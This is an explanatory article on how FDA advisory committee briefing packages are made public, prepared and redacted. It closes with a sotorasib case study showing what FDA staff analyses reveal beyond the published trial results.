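# FDA advisory committee briefing documents as an intermediate layer of disclosure

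## What the committees are and what the public can see without them

An advisory committee of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is a panel of outside experts and representatives that advises the agency, usually in public, on the products it regulates. The FDA decides whether companies may sell new drugs, vaccines and many medical devices in the United States, and most of the evidence behind those decisions is confidential. But when the FDA takes a product to a committee, it sends the members a briefing package with the company's case for the product and the FDA staff's assessment. It publishes the package shortly before the meeting, after removing information exempt from disclosure. For a drug still under review, this is usually the most detailed account the public can get.

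### From first trial to decision

The sponsor, the company that applies for a new drug's approval, must file an investigational new drug application with the FDA before it runs a US trial to support that drug. *A Taxpayer-Funded Clinical Trials Registry and Results Database* (Turner, 2004), written by a former FDA reviewer of psychiatric drugs, describes the process. The application contains the trial's protocol, which fixes in advance what the trial will measure and how the sponsor will analyse it. The sponsor submits protocols for later trials as amendments. The FDA therefore knows about these trials before anyone knows their results.

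After the trials, the sponsor submits a new drug application. A physician, a statistician, a pharmacologist and other FDA staff write long reviews of it, and they often rerun the analyses on the sponsor's raw data, using the statistical methods in the original protocol. Their superiors then write shorter reviews. The agency either approves the drug for the proposed use or sends the sponsor a complete response letter, in which it explains why it will not approve the application in its present form.

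Besides the main trials, the application, or dossier, contains the other animal and human studies of the drug, tests of its stability, purity and potency, and details of its formulation and manufacture. It also contains a summary about as detailed as a medical journal article. Under the drug application rules, which CustomsMobile reproduces, the FDA may give that summary to advisory committee members.

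Nearly all of this stays closed during the review. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), the agency does not disclose that an application exists before it sends an approval letter, unless the fact is already public. Even then, the data stay closed until approval, with one exception. The same rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2001) lets the FDA Commissioner release a summary of selected safety and effectiveness data when the public needs it to consider a pending issue, and gives an open session of an advisory committee as its example. The Code of Federal Regulations (2012) has a matching provision for vaccines and other biological products.

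The secrecy is mainly for commercial reasons. According to FDA's *Disclosing Information Provided to Advisory Committees*, a draft guidance of December 1999, a competitor might use full reports of safety and effectiveness data to win approval for its own product, but could not use a summary that way. Consistent with this, the FDA treats the full data as disclosable once it could approve a generic copy of the drug, because by then a rival has little need of them. This commercial concern is a fair argument for withholding full reports and manufacturing details, but a much weaker one for withholding the fact that the FDA has refused a drug or the staff's reasons for refusing it.

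### The layers of disclosure

What does reach the public comes in documents of very different depth. The table runs roughly from the least detailed to the most.

| Document | Who writes it | When outsiders can read it | What it holds about the trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press release | Sponsor | When the sponsor chooses | What the sponsor selects |
| Label | Sponsor, subject to FDA approval | At approval | A few paragraphs |
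| Journal article | Investigators, often with the sponsor | On publication, if it comes | Usually one trial, as its authors analyse it |
| Trial registry entry | Usually the sponsor | From registration | The trial's existence and design, sometimes results |
| Briefing package | Sponsor and FDA staff, separately | Shortly before a committee meeting, if there is one | Summaries and critique of the main evidence |
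| Review package | FDA staff | After approval | Often tens of pages on effectiveness alone |
| Full application | Sponsor | Mostly never | Full study reports and raw data |

FDA reviewers have the protocols and know of every trial that the sponsor planned to rely on, which matters more than the difference in length between these documents. A reader who has only the journal article usually cannot check whether the main finding is the one that the trial set out to test or one picked after seeing the data, and cannot count the trials that never reached a journal. Registries should reveal such trials, but in their early years they did so badly. Turner cites a count of 127 industry-sponsored cancer trials that belonged in the federal registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, of which sponsors had entered only 48%.

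Turner's example is the antidepressant paroxetine. A review article reported that its controlled-release form had worked against panic disorder in three well-designed studies. The FDA's statistical reviewer found only one of the three strongly positive. The second failed on its protocol's primary analysis (p = 0.38) and succeeded only on a secondary one (p = 0.039). The third failed on both (p = 0.33 and 0.57). A p-value is the probability of a result at least as strong as the one observed if the drug did nothing, and values below 0.05 are customarily counted as statistically significant. Unpublished trials can also favour the drug. For generalised anxiety disorder, Turner found one published placebo-controlled study of paroxetine and three in the FDA's review. Of the two unpublished studies, one was positive and the other marginally positive.

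These comparisons were possible only because the FDA had approved the drug for those uses and posted its reviews. In 2004 it posted reviews inconsistently, even for approved uses. It had posted none for paroxetine in depressed children, the use over which New York's attorney general was then suing the manufacturer. Turner notes that this was probably because the FDA had never approved that use.

### The gap before a decision and after a refusal

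For most drugs, the most detailed public document thus appears only after the FDA's decision, and only if the drug is approved. In Relias Media's *More Transparency Might Bolster Trust in FDA Advisory Committees*, Peter Lurie, president of the Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, describes the effect on outsiders: "You don't know that the drug has been turned down." Unless the sponsor discloses its application, they may not even know that it applied.

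Even when the FDA approves a drug, it may withhold its review of a use it refused. The maker of Bextra, a painkiller, asked the FDA to approve four uses. The agency approved three and refused the fourth, acute pain. When it later released its reviews, it withheld the medical officer's pages on acute pain, although doctors were prescribing the drug for that use. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, sued, and the FDA then released most of the withheld material.

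The gap has narrowed somewhat since 2025, when the FDA began publishing complete response letters. Fierce Biotech reported in July 2026 that the agency had paused the practice in April and then resumed it. These letters list the deficiencies, but only after the FDA has made its decision.

An advisory committee meeting gives the public information before the FDA decides on a drug. The announcement reveals that an application exists, the briefing package shows how FDA staff see the evidence, and members of the public may speak during the open public hearing. But the FDA generally chooses whether to hold a meeting, and many drugs never get one.

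### Who sits on the committees

About 30 committees advise the FDA, according to *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. They cover drugs, biological products, medical devices and tobacco. Most specialise; the Oncologic Drugs Advisory Committee (ODAC), for example, advises on cancer drugs.

Most members are standing members who serve terms of up to four years. The FDA usually recruits them through a public call for nominations, though the health secretary and the FDA Commissioner can also appoint people directly. For a particular meeting, the agency may add temporary members who know the disease or the method at issue. The two committees that review opioid painkillers, for example, have 11 core voting members each, including one who represents consumers, but GAO found that the FDA invited an average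 of about 29 members to each of their 17 meetings between June 2018 and May 2025. Some were joint meetings, but even together the two committees have only 22 core voters, so temporary members must have taken a good share of the seats.

A committee may also have one industry representative, who does not vote and is exempt from the conflict-of-interest requirements. In April 2025 the Commissioner announced that the FDA would remove these representatives wherever the law allowed.

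Committees often vote on a direct question, such as whether the FDA should approve the drug. The vote does not bind the agency, which weighs it along with the discussion before deciding.

### What the law requires

The meetings are open because of the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 (FACA), which governs advisory committees across the federal government. Congress thought such committees useful. It also feared, according to the federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit, 1999), that they would multiply at great cost and that industry and other special interests would dominate them. The court said the Act requires a committee to file a charter before it starts work, announce its meetings in advance, open them to the public, keep detailed minutes and make its documents available. However, the FDA sometimes closes part of a meeting, and it also convenes "expert panels" that its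 officials told GAO are not covered by the Act.

Section 10(b) creates the duty that produces the public briefing package. *Public Access to Records (FACA)* (Dean, 2000), a memorandum to the officials who manage federal committees, sets out the section's text. The duty covers reports, working papers, drafts, studies and other documents "made available to or prepared for or by" a committee. Because of the words "made available to", it applies to what the sponsor and the FDA staff give the members as well as what the committee writes itself.

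The section applies "subject to" the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which entitles anyone to request federal records and lists the grounds on which an agency may withhold them. For drug applications, the relevant grounds are trade secrets and confidential commercial information, which fall under Exemption 4, and personal privacy, which protects trial participants. Agencies can normally use Exemption 5 to withhold records of their internal deliberations, but Dean notes that they cannot use it to withhold records of an advisory committee's deliberations.

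FOIA requests can take months, so a right to briefing papers that depended on them would be useless to anyone preparing for a meeting. In *Food Chemical News v. Department of Health and Human Services* (1992), which a trade newsletter brought over another committee's papers, the D.C. Circuit held that nobody needs to file a request for section 10(b) material that is not exempt. The agency must make it available on its own initiative and, "whenever practicable," before or on the day of the meeting.

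### The lawsuit that opened the packages

The FDA's drug centre, which handles prescription and over-the-counter medicines, did not act on that holding for several years. In 1998 alone, 30 sponsors sent the centre 38 packages for open meetings on new drugs, according to FDA's *Draft Guidance for Industry on Disclosing Information Provided to Advisory Committees* (1999).

Public Citizen's Health Research Group sued the FDA in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia on 21 January 1999. One of the group's lawyers had already represented the newsletter in the same court, in *Food Chemical News v. Advisory Committee* (1991). The docket of *Public Citizen Heal. v. FDA* (1999) lists one count under FACA and two under FOIA. The FOIA counts concerned records on Celebrex, an arthritis painkiller. Its maker, G.D. Searle, and the drug industry's trade association joined the case as defendants.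 In May Judge James Robertson refused the FDA more time on the FACA count and told it to file its motion at once. The parties settled that count in two steps, on 9 July and 27 September 1999.

The July terms, outlined in the trade newsletter Pink Sheet's *Public Citizen/FDA Settlement Will Speed Access To Advisory Committee Info*, would give the public the briefing information for non-confidential meetings on or before the day of the meeting. The FDA carried out the settlement through a notice in the Federal Register (1999) on 30 November, which covered the drug centre's open meetings from 1 January 2000. It undertook to use the Commissioner's existing discretion to release summaries in a way consistent with FACA and FOIA, rather than rewrite its confidentiality rule.

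Public Citizen's *After Being Pressured, FDA Posts Committee Materials on Web* (2001) dates the settlement to January 2000 and says the FDA promised to publish the materials 24 hours ahead. The docket dates both parts of the settlement to 1999, but the FDA's draft guidance from December of that year does include the 24-hour interval.

Pink Sheet's *FDA Advisory Cmte. Material Disclosure To Debut With Bayer ProMem Review* (2000) named ProMem, for Alzheimer's disease, and Novantrone, for multiple sclerosis, as the first two drugs whose briefing packages the FDA was due to publish. On 27 January, the day before the Novantrone meeting, the FDA posted hundreds of pages on that drug, including a memorandum to the committee from an FDA director. BioCentury's *FDA's Novantrone concerns* (2000) could report the agency's doubts while the application was still pending.

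Judge Robertson ruled on the FOIA counts that same month. According to Pink Sheet's *Celebrex information disclosure*, he ordered the release of raw patient data from the Celebrex committee packet but let the FDA withhold the names of Searle's investigators. This was nearly the opposite of the FDA's draft guidance, then only weeks old, which treated full reports of raw data as ordinarily exempt from disclosure and the names of principal investigators as ordinarily public. Robertson suspended the release order in February while the government considered an appeal, and he dismissed the case in May.

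Openness also gave the FDA a reason to put less in the packages, since section 10(b) covers only what the committee receives. In October 1999 Nancy Smith, an FDA official, told a meeting of regulatory professionals that the agency would ask committees narrower questions to reduce the amount of application data it had to give them. Her statement does not establish whether the agency did so.

The settlement left unmet a 1979 FDA regulation that requires the agency to release written material to the public at the same time as to the committee. Public Citizen's *Comments on FDA Proposed Changes to Disclosure of Information* said that, as far as the group knew, the agency had never complied. FDA's *Public Hearing Before a Public Advisory Committee* (2001) proposed to replace the requirement with "whenever practicable", arguing that simultaneous release would harm the committees' work because members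 would have to wait for their papers while staff removed exempt material. Public Citizen answered that the public needs as much time as the experts to understand complex data, and asked for the FDA's reviews at least 14 days before a meeting. Pink Sheet's *FDA advisory committee documents* reported that the agency withdrew the fast-track version of the change after the objection but kept the ordinary proposal open.

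FDA's *Guidance for Industry* (2008) later extended a common procedure to all of the agency's open committee meetings and called for briefing materials to be released at least two full business days before a meeting. FindLaw's January 2025 text of the regulation still called for release "at the same time".

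## How a briefing package is prepared, redacted and published

FDA's *Advisory Committee Meetings* (2008), the guidance that introduced the two-day minimum, also gives a timetable for preparing the package. It replaced separate drafts for drugs, biological products and devices. The guidance is not binding, but sponsors have good reason to follow it because if a document is late, the agency does not intend to give it to members before the meeting.

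People other than the sponsor and FDA staff may also send papers to the committee, but the FDA treats those as public from the start and does not count them as briefing materials.

### The calendar

The FDA counts business days back from the first day of the meeting. It notifies the sponsor on day 55, about eleven weeks before the meeting. The sponsor then follows one of two tracks, depending on whether it claims that anything in its document is exempt from disclosure.

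| Business days before the meeting | Sponsor claims exempt material | Sponsor claims none |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | FDA notifies the sponsor | Same |
| 42 | Sponsor submits a complete version and a redacted one | Sponsor is still writing |
| 34 | FDA tells the sponsor whether it accepts the redactions | Sponsor is still writing |
| 33 to 29 | The two discuss any disagreement | Sponsor is still writing |
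| 28 | FDA gives its final decision on the redactions | Sponsor is still writing |
| 22 | Sponsor submits its final version or versions | Sponsor submits its only version |
| 21 to 14 | FDA sends members both complete documents, and sends the sponsor the public version of the FDA's | Same |
| 13 to 9 | Sponsor may object to what the FDA's document would disclose | Same |
| 7 | FDA rules on any objections and sends both documents for posting | Same |
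| At least 2 full days | FDA publishes both documents | Same |

With its first notice, the FDA explains what the meeting will focus on and may suggest what the sponsor should cover. Redaction takes time, but the FDA doesn't start the process much sooner because it may not yet have worked out which issues the committee should discuss, and a document written that early may miss them.

On either track, the sponsor submits its final text on day 22, before it can expect the FDA's document, which arrives on day 21 at the earliest. The sponsor therefore usually has to answer the agency's criticisms at the meeting rather than in its own document. If the FDA publishes on the last permitted day, the sponsor has the agency's critique for 12 to 19 business days before the public sees it.

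The FDA posts its own briefing document and the sponsor's at the same time. It puts a notice beside the sponsor's document that the statements are the sponsor's own, that the agency does not necessarily agree with them and that it has made no final determination. It asks sponsors to leave out promotional claims, such as clinical conclusions that go beyond the data, and it may post a correction if a sponsor includes one anyway. If the agency cannot post the documents in time, it hands out paper copies at the meeting.

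When a committee meets for two days to discuss a different drug each day, both sponsors' deadlines are set by the first day, but the FDA times the publication of each package by the day its drug will be discussed. The sponsor of the second drug therefore gets no extra time to write, and the public may have to wait an extra day for that drug's package.

### What the FDA releases and what it withholds

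FDA gives sponsors a list of material it will generally release and a list of material it will generally treat as exempt from disclosure. The table arranges the main items by subject.

| Subject | Generally released | Generally withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Results | Summaries of safety, effectiveness and adverse reactions, with written analysis | Raw data from human, animal and laboratory studies |
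| Methods | Trial protocols, statistical protocols and statistical analyses | |
| The product | A general description, and anything proposed for the label | Formulation details not on the label; engineering details outside both the proposed label and the agenda |
| Manufacture and business | | Manufacturing process, quality control, suppliers, customers, costs and failure rates |
| People | | Details whose release would be an unwarranted invasion of privacy |
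| Other | Slides for the meeting, references, anything the sponsor has already made public | |

Both lists have exceptions. A sponsor can keep an item on the first list from being made public by showing that disclosure is likely to cause the sponsor substantial competitive harm. The burden of proof is on the sponsor, which matters because the first list covers most of what a committee debates.

The FDA concedes that some of this information might be confidential earlier in a product's development. It releases it at this stage under the Commissioner's power to disclose summaries, if the information is relevant to the issues before the committee. The agency argues that members often need these materials to judge a product, that sponsors routinely discuss them in open session, and that everyone involved knows this will happen.

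The FDA defines raw data as a complete set of case report forms (the records investigators fill in for each trial participant), of tabulations of those forms, or of line listings, which set out the data row by row. Anything that summarises results for one or more participants counts as a summary instead, and may include examples of specific findings. A package can therefore describe an individual case, such as a death during a trial, as long as it protects the person's privacy.

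Much of the package's value to an outside expert comes from its protocols and statistical analyses. A reader can use the protocol to check whether the result the sponsor emphasises is the one the trial set out to measure. But the reader cannot rerun the analysis without the raw data, and has to rely on FDA staff to have done so.

Committee members receive the full package, including the passages left out of the public version. The FDA identifies the exempt material for them and tells them in writing not to discuss it in open session. Under the agency's meeting rules, which CustomsMobile reproduces, a sponsor or FDA official presents this material in a closed portion of the meeting but must present any releasable summary of it in the open portion. A regulation in FindLaw's *Written submissions to an advisory committee* also entitles members to request any other material the FDA holds that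 they think necessary for an independent judgement, such as the raw data behind a summary.

A member may therefore vote partly on information they cannot mention in public. This should seldom matter much when the dispute is over trial results, since the summaries are public. It could matter more when the question is whether the sponsor can make the product consistently, because manufacturing and quality-control information is normally exempt from disclosure.

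### Who wins a dispute over redactions

A sponsor that wants to withhold material must identify it and give reasons. The redacted copy should show exactly how much text is missing, for example by noting that five pages were removed, and the sponsor should explain in detail why each passage is exempt. The FDA's disclosure staff receive both the redacted and complete versions, and its review staff receive the complete one. If the agency disagrees with a proposed redaction, the two sides have about a week to discuss it before the FDA decides.

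A sponsor might black out a table of side effects at two doses because a rival could use it to choose a dose for its own drug. The FDA would probably regard the table as a summary of safety data and reject the redaction unless the sponsor could show substantial harm. After a rejection, the sponsor could let the table appear, remove it from the document, or ask a federal court to block its release. (The FDA lists four options at this stage, but two are the paperwork for cases where the sides agree.) If the sponsor goes to court, the FDA will withhold the disputed material while the case is pending and may postpone the meeting. A company waiting for approval has little to gain from a postponement, so the FDA's decision is likely to stand in most disputes.

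The FDA decides what a sponsor may redact from its briefing document, but not what the sponsor must include. If the FDA refuses to let the sponsor redact a table, the sponsor can delete it, and then neither the public nor the committee will see it in the sponsor's document.

The main safeguard against this is the FDA's own document, where staff can include the same figures. The sponsor cannot delete them. It can only object that they are confidential and sue if the agency overrules it. The calendar has no step at which the sponsor can have the FDA's criticisms softened because it considers them unfair, although a company could try to present a complaint about tone as one about confidentiality.

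The FDA also warns sponsors that they will find it hard to claim an exemption from disclosure for information they intend to present in open session. If the agency accepts a claim, the sponsor should not discuss that information publicly at the meeting. A sponsor therefore should not withhold an unfavourable analysis from the public version and then quote its favourable parts to the committee in open session.

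Only the sponsor and the FDA take part in deciding what to redact. The sponsor argues for withholding material, and only the FDA's staff can argue for releasing it. The agency has some interest in openness because it wants a full public discussion, but it also wants to avoid a lawsuit and keep the meeting on schedule. Outsiders first see the redactions when the package is published, too late to contest them before the committee meets.

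### The reward for claiming no secrets

A sponsor that claims exempt material has 13 business days after the FDA's notice to submit its document, while a sponsor that claims none has 33. The extra four weeks are available because the FDA doesn't need a second version, a review of redactions or a negotiation. A sponsor that claims no exempt material can also keep revising until day 22, whereas one that does can't add new documents or information after the agency's decision on day 28.

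The FDA openly offers this as an incentive and strongly encourages sponsors to accept it. Sponsors that accept mark their documents as available for public release. The agency then checks the documents for completeness and personal information but not for trade secrets, so sponsors are responsible for any that remain.

The FDA discourages excessive claims of secrecy by offering sponsors time to prepare for a meeting that may decide whether their product reaches the market. This is one of the better parts of the design because the agency does not have to punish such claims or win an argument about each one. Most of the information that a committee needs is releasable anyway.

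The incentive only discourages sponsors from claiming that material is confidential, however, and a sponsor can avoid making that claim by leaving the sensitive material out. A document with no redactions may therefore disclose everything relevant, or it may omit the difficult parts. A reader cannot tell which from the sponsor's document alone and has to compare it with the FDA's.

### One document instead of two

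When the sponsor and the FDA write separate documents, both describe the same trial design and measures of success, and committee members have to compare them to find where the two sides disagree. Since a pilot on 17 December 2019, the FDA's cancer centre has offered sponsors a combined document for ODAC meetings. According to the FDA's description of the scheme, *Project Point/Counterpoint*, the centre had used the format for 13 products or topics at eight meetings by December 2024.

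FDA (2024) set out the procedure in a draft guidance. The agency sends the sponsor a blank template within two weeks of deciding that a product will go to the Oncologic Drugs Advisory Committee. The sponsor fills in its sections, which may run to 35 pages including tables and figures, plus up to 20 pages of appendices, and submits the document at least eight weeks before the meeting. FDA staff complete their own review of the application and then add their assessment in separate sections, so readers can see the agency's response next to the sponsor's position on each issue.

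Neither the FDA nor the sponsor edits the other's text. If the FDA thinks a statement by the sponsor is wrong, it has to say so in its own section. The sponsor does not see the agency's sections until the document is final, and the two do not discuss the content while writing. The sponsor cannot revise its sections after submitting them, although an addendum or a list of errors can follow.

The combined format is a clear improvement for readers. In separate documents, a sponsor can devote pages to its best result while the FDA devotes pages to a different one, and a reader may not notice that neither has addressed the other's point. The combined format makes it much easier to see when one side has not addressed an issue. The page limit also forces the sponsor to choose what matters, though specialists presumably lose some detail that a longer document would have included.

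The combined format is less attractive to the sponsor. Eight weeks is about 40 business days, so the combined document is due almost as early as one containing information claimed as confidential, and a sponsor that makes no such claim loses most of the extra time it would otherwise have had. The FDA offsets some of this loss by telling ODAC sponsors about the meeting sooner, which for an application under standard review means no later than the filing meeting, early in the review. The combined format also gives FDA staff several weeks to respond to the sponsor's final text, and the sponsor cannot reply until the meeting. Under the 2008 calendar, staff have little time to respond before their own document goes to members.

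The joint briefing document format is officially optional, but in practice sponsors may be less free to decline it. Citeline's *US FDA Expects Joint AdComm Briefing Document, Oncology Chief Says* reported that Richard Pazdur, then head of the cancer centre, told an ODAC meeting that sponsors who declined the format should be ready to explain why. A company with an application before him would probably take that remark seriously.

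Citeline's *Point-Counterpoint* reported that most of the drug centre's other offices were likely to keep separate documents. It also quoted Caleb Alexander, a former member of the committee on nervous system drugs, who considered a joint document risky and cited the experience with Aduhelm (aducanumab), Biogen's Alzheimer's drug. A joint document can blur the line between the agency's judgement and the company's, and the committee needs the agency's to be independent. The draft's ban on collaboration and on editing the other side's text removes much of that risk if both sides observe it.

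The FDA took comments on the draft until 28 February 2025 but does not appear to have finalised it. The FDA's *Oncology Center of Excellence Guidance Documents*, a list with entries up to May 2026, still shows it as a draft. The agency can still use the format, as it had for five years before it issued the draft, but the rules on separation remain proposals that it could change.

### Two days to read it

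Both formats give the public the same short time to read the package. For a Thursday meeting, the FDA could publish it so late that the public has only Tuesday and Wednesday to read it. By then, committee members will have had the complete version for 12 to 19 business days.

Two days is enough for a reporter to find the FDA's main objections and publish them before the meeting, as BioCentury did for Novantrone with even less notice, but it gives a statistician little time to compare the protocol with the reported results, find the relevant earlier trials and write something useful to the committee. A committee may also set a cutoff date for written submissions. If that date falls before the package is published, outsiders cannot submit a written response to it.

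The FDA's later calendar makes it hard to sustain the agency's 2001 argument against releasing documents to members and the public simultaneously, which was that members would have to wait for redaction. When a sponsor claims secrets, the public version of its document is final by day 22, before members have received anything. If the sponsor claims none, the document only needs a check for personal information. The FDA sends the sponsor the public version of its own document in the same period that members receive the complete one. After that, the calendar allows time only for the sponsor's objections, which the agency settles by day 7.

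The FDA could therefore publish both documents about a week before the meeting without giving the members, the sponsor or its own staff any less time. The present calendar allows up to five business days just for posting. Public Citizen noticed the same unused time in 2001, when the FDA's drafts required materials to be ready for posting seven business days before a meeting but guaranteed publication only 24 hours before it. The group also suggested that reviewers put their comments on formulation and manufacture in a separate part, so that the rest would need no redaction. In 2008 the FDA recommended much the same separation to sponsors but did not use it to publish earlier.

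The FDA can publish earlier in some cases. Public Citizen reported that the agency posted the papers for a meeting of 24 May 2001 on 15 May. The meeting concerned a petition about the safety of Cardura, a blood pressure drug, rather than an application for a new product, so the papers may have raised fewer confidentiality questions. In its 2008 guidance, the agency says it will try to publish more than two full days ahead when a package contains nothing that could be a trade secret or confidential commercial information, as is usual for meetings on general policy.

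The 1979 rule on simultaneous release was still in the federal code when CustomsMobile checked it in February 2026. It covers only non-exempt material, so it would not force the FDA to publish secrets. Unlike a guidance, a regulation binds the agency, so it is odd that the FDA has organised its practice around the guidance for so long.

### Who decides what the package is about

The FDA also strongly influences the contents before redaction begins. It chooses the focus of the meeting and tells sponsors to include only information related to the issue before the committee. If the FDA asks the committee whether a drug's benefit outweighs one particular risk, the package will be about that benefit and that risk, even if some reviewers are worried about a different weakness in the application.

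Narrowing a meeting makes sense because a committee cannot usefully discuss, in a day or so, all of an application that took a company years to assemble. Members' right to request more material gives them some protection against being limited to the FDA's package, but only if they suspect that something is missing and know what to ask for. The public has no similar right.

The written document matters even more when FDA staff do not present their views at the meeting. Public Citizen's *Petition to Include an FDA Staff Presentation at Certain Advisory Committee Meetings* reported that the FDA had given no oral presentation on the product at 49 drug committee meetings since 1997. It asked the agency to require one whenever a committee discusses a specific product, because otherwise members hear the sponsor's case without a spoken reply.

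The same group had earlier made a more serious complaint. In September 1998 it sent a questionnaire to 172 FDA medical officers, the physicians who review new drug applications, and 53 (31%) replied. Lurie and Wolfe, in *FDA Medical Officers Report Lower Standards Permit Dangerous Drug Approvals*, reported that eight officers described 14 occasions in the previous three years on which someone, usually the office director, had told them not to present their own opinion or data to an advisory committee. In each case, presenting it might have made approval less likely. Thirteen officers also said that a supervisor had asked them to change their opinion about a drug. Of the nine who specified the direction of the change, seven said it was towards approval.

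The survey has obvious weaknesses. Public Citizen was campaigning against what it saw as hasty approvals, and officers with a grievance may have been more willing to reply. The group promised anonymity and did not ask for drug names, so nobody can check the incidents. The question also combined opinions and data, although withholding data from a committee is much worse than asking a reviewer to keep a personal view out of a presentation. Some respondents defended the agency. One wrote that such an instruction would break agency policy, and another, who had received one, thought in retrospect that it was appropriate and had improved the presentation.

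Lurie and Wolfe replied that a low response rate could not inflate a count of events, which is correct, and that the true number was probably higher. Even if none of the officers who failed to reply had received such an instruction, the eight who reported one would make up almost 5% of the 172 physicians reviewing new drugs. That is a small minority, but too many to dismiss if the accounts are accurate. The survey cannot show how common the practice is now, because it predates both the routine publication of packages and the 2008 guidance.

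Publication may discourage managers from telling staff to leave out a reviewer's concern, because they risk embarrassment if the omission comes out later. But no step in the calendar would detect this, because the checks begin only when the FDA's document is complete, and a manager can have the concern removed before then. Outsiders have the best chance of finding the omission after the vote, if the FDA approves the drug and publishes the staff reviews. They can then compare those reviews with the briefing package.

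## What the packages reveal that other public documents do not

The briefing package for sotorasib (Lumakras), Amgen's lung cancer drug, shows how much these documents can add to a published trial. *The Lancet* published the trial, CodeBreaK 200, in February 2023, and the FDA's cancer drug committee, ODAC, met to discuss it on 5 October that year. The headline results suggested that sotorasib held cancer back slightly longer than chemotherapy did. In the briefing document, FDA staff gave reasons to doubt that anyone could say how much longer.

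Jiang, Yang and Li, cancer researchers in Beijing, compared published trial reports with the FDA's analyses in a 2025 Viewpoint in *JAMA Oncology*, using sotorasib as one of three examples. According to Craven (2025), in *Experts recommend increased visibility for regulatory analysis of primary clinical trial data*, they found that the published reports disclosed the FDA's concern about patients dropping out of the sotorasib trial early, but not its other concerns about the trial's conduct.

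### The published result

Sotorasib is a tablet for lung cancers with the KRAS G12C mutation, which about 13% of patients with lung adenocarcinoma have. In May 2021 the FDA gave it accelerated approval, which rests on a measure thought likely to predict benefit and requires later trials to confirm that benefit. In the first trial, which had no comparison group, tumours shrank substantially in 36% of patients.

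In CodeBreaK 200, the confirmatory trial, Amgen randomly assigned 345 patients to sotorasib or to docetaxel, a chemotherapy. Patients and doctors knew who was taking which drug, which the FDA accepted as unavoidable because sotorasib is a tablet and docetaxel is an infusion. The main measure was progression-free survival, the time until a patient's cancer grows or the patient dies. Central reviewers, radiologists who did not know which drug a patient was taking, judged from scans whether the cancer had grown.

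Healio's *FDA panel* gives the published figures. Median progression-free survival was 5.6 months on sotorasib and 4.5 months on docetaxel. The hazard ratio was 0.66, so at any given time patients on sotorasib had about two-thirds the risk of progression or death of those on docetaxel. The 95% confidence interval was 0.51 to 0.86; if such an interval includes 1, the result is not statistically significant. Patients on sotorasib did not live longer, with a median survival of 10.6 months against 11.3 on docetaxel, but fewer of them had severe side effects attributed to treatment (33.1% against 40.4%).

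### A five-week gain between six-week scans

In its briefing document, FDA (2023) reported the same headline figures and then tested them. Patients had scans every six weeks for most of the first year. A scan can show that a cancer has grown since the previous scan, but not when it grew. The two medians differed by about five weeks, less than the time between scans.

FDA statisticians therefore repeated the analysis, assuming that growth could have begun at any point between two scans. The medians became 4.47 months for sotorasib and 4.30 for docetaxel, a difference of about five days. The hazard ratio hardly changed, at 0.71 (0.54 to 0.95).

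These two results are compatible because a median describes only the point at which half the patients have progressed or died, while the hazard ratio draws on the whole period. In their slides for the meeting, *Sotorasib for KRAS G12C Mutated Locally Advanced or Metastatic Nonsquamous Non-Small Cell*, Puthiamadathil, Song and Vellanki (2023) described a modest early gap between the groups that shrank until about seven months and then widened, when few patients were left to measure. The medians happen to fall where the gap was narrow. The five-day figure therefore shows that the published five-week difference is an unreliable measure of sotorasib's benefit, but not that the drug gives patients only five more days.

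Amgen argued that the result was robust because the hazard ratio stayed much the same in every analysis. FDA staff agreed that the ratio was stable, but said that the same ratio can correspond to very different amounts of extra time, and that they also needed to look at the medians, the curves and the number of events. This is a fair answer, since a patient choosing between two drugs wants to know how much extra time to expect.

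The document also disclosed advice that the FDA had given Amgen privately during the trial. The agency had recommended making overall survival a primary measure. It had warned that a gain in progression-free survival would need to be large enough to be clinically meaningful or come with a significant gain in overall survival. CodeBreaK 200 produced no gain in overall survival, and the FDA considered the gain in progression-free survival marginal.

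The package gives the background to trial changes that outside readers had already noticed. *Twelve ESMO Congress 2022 breakthroughs*, in which practising oncologists reviewed the trial's first conference presentation, noted that Amgen had cut the planned number of patients from 650 to 330 partway through and had begun to let docetaxel patients switch to sotorasib, without further explanation. According to the FDA's document, the agency and Amgen met in February 2021 because they were concerned that doctors and patients no longer thought the two treatments were equally likely to help. Letting patients switch was meant to keep them from dropping out, but 99% of patients had enrolled before their hospitals put the change into effect.

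### Patients who refused the comparison drug

Of the 174 patients assigned to docetaxel, 23 (13%) never took it, compared with two of the 171 assigned to sotorasib. The 23 had enrolled at 18 sites, so a few careless clinics cannot explain the difference. FDA staff thought publicity might explain it. Amgen had been announcing promising results for sotorasib since before the trial began, and docetaxel was known to work poorly.

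Randomisation makes two groups comparable at the start, but they may not stay comparable if many patients leave one of them. Most of the 23 patients who left the comparison group withdrew their consent, and the analysis censored them, counting them only up to the day they entered the trial. Censoring assumes that these patients would have fared about as well as those who stayed. If they would have fared better, the trial exaggerated sotorasib's advantage.

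To see how much this could matter, the statisticians gave progression times drawn from the best half of all patients to the 20 docetaxel patients who had no scan after the trial began. The confidence interval then included 1. In a second test, they found that it would include 1 only if those 20 patients had a risk of progression at least 55% lower than the patients who stayed.

That is a strong assumption, and the FDA had little evidence for it. The patients who withdrew had slightly more liver metastases, which in this trial were associated with a worse outcome. But fewer of them smoked and more had tumours that lacked a protein called PD-L1, both of which were associated with a longer time to progression. FDA staff acknowledged that they could not tell which way the missing patients' data would have moved the result. Their tests show that the finding was fragile but give no reason to think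 it was false.

### Doctors who knew which drug they were judging

The patients' own doctors also read the scans, and they knew who was taking sotorasib. A doctor who favoured the new drug might declare progression early in a docetaxel patient, who could then switch, and late in a sotorasib patient, who could then stay on treatment. Puthiamadathil and colleagues counted the cases in which doctors and central reviewers disagreed about when the disease had progressed. The doctors declared progression earlier than the reviewers in 46 of 67 cases on docetaxel (69%) and 52 of 89 on sotorasib (58%).

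The difference is in the direction bias would produce, but with so few cases, a gap this large could easily arise by chance. This was probably the weakest of the FDA's signals.

The switching itself was a more serious problem. Of the 46 docetaxel patients who switched to sotorasib, 19 did so after their doctor had found progression but before the central reviewers had. Later scans would have reflected the new drug, so the analysis counted these patients only up to their last scan before the switch. Their median survival after the doctor's finding was 18.9 months, against 11.8 for the other 27, and their risk of death was 58% lower (hazard ratio 0.42, confidence interval 0.19 to 0.95). The comparison is small and the interval is wide, but the difference suggests that the analysis left out some of the docetaxel group's better results.

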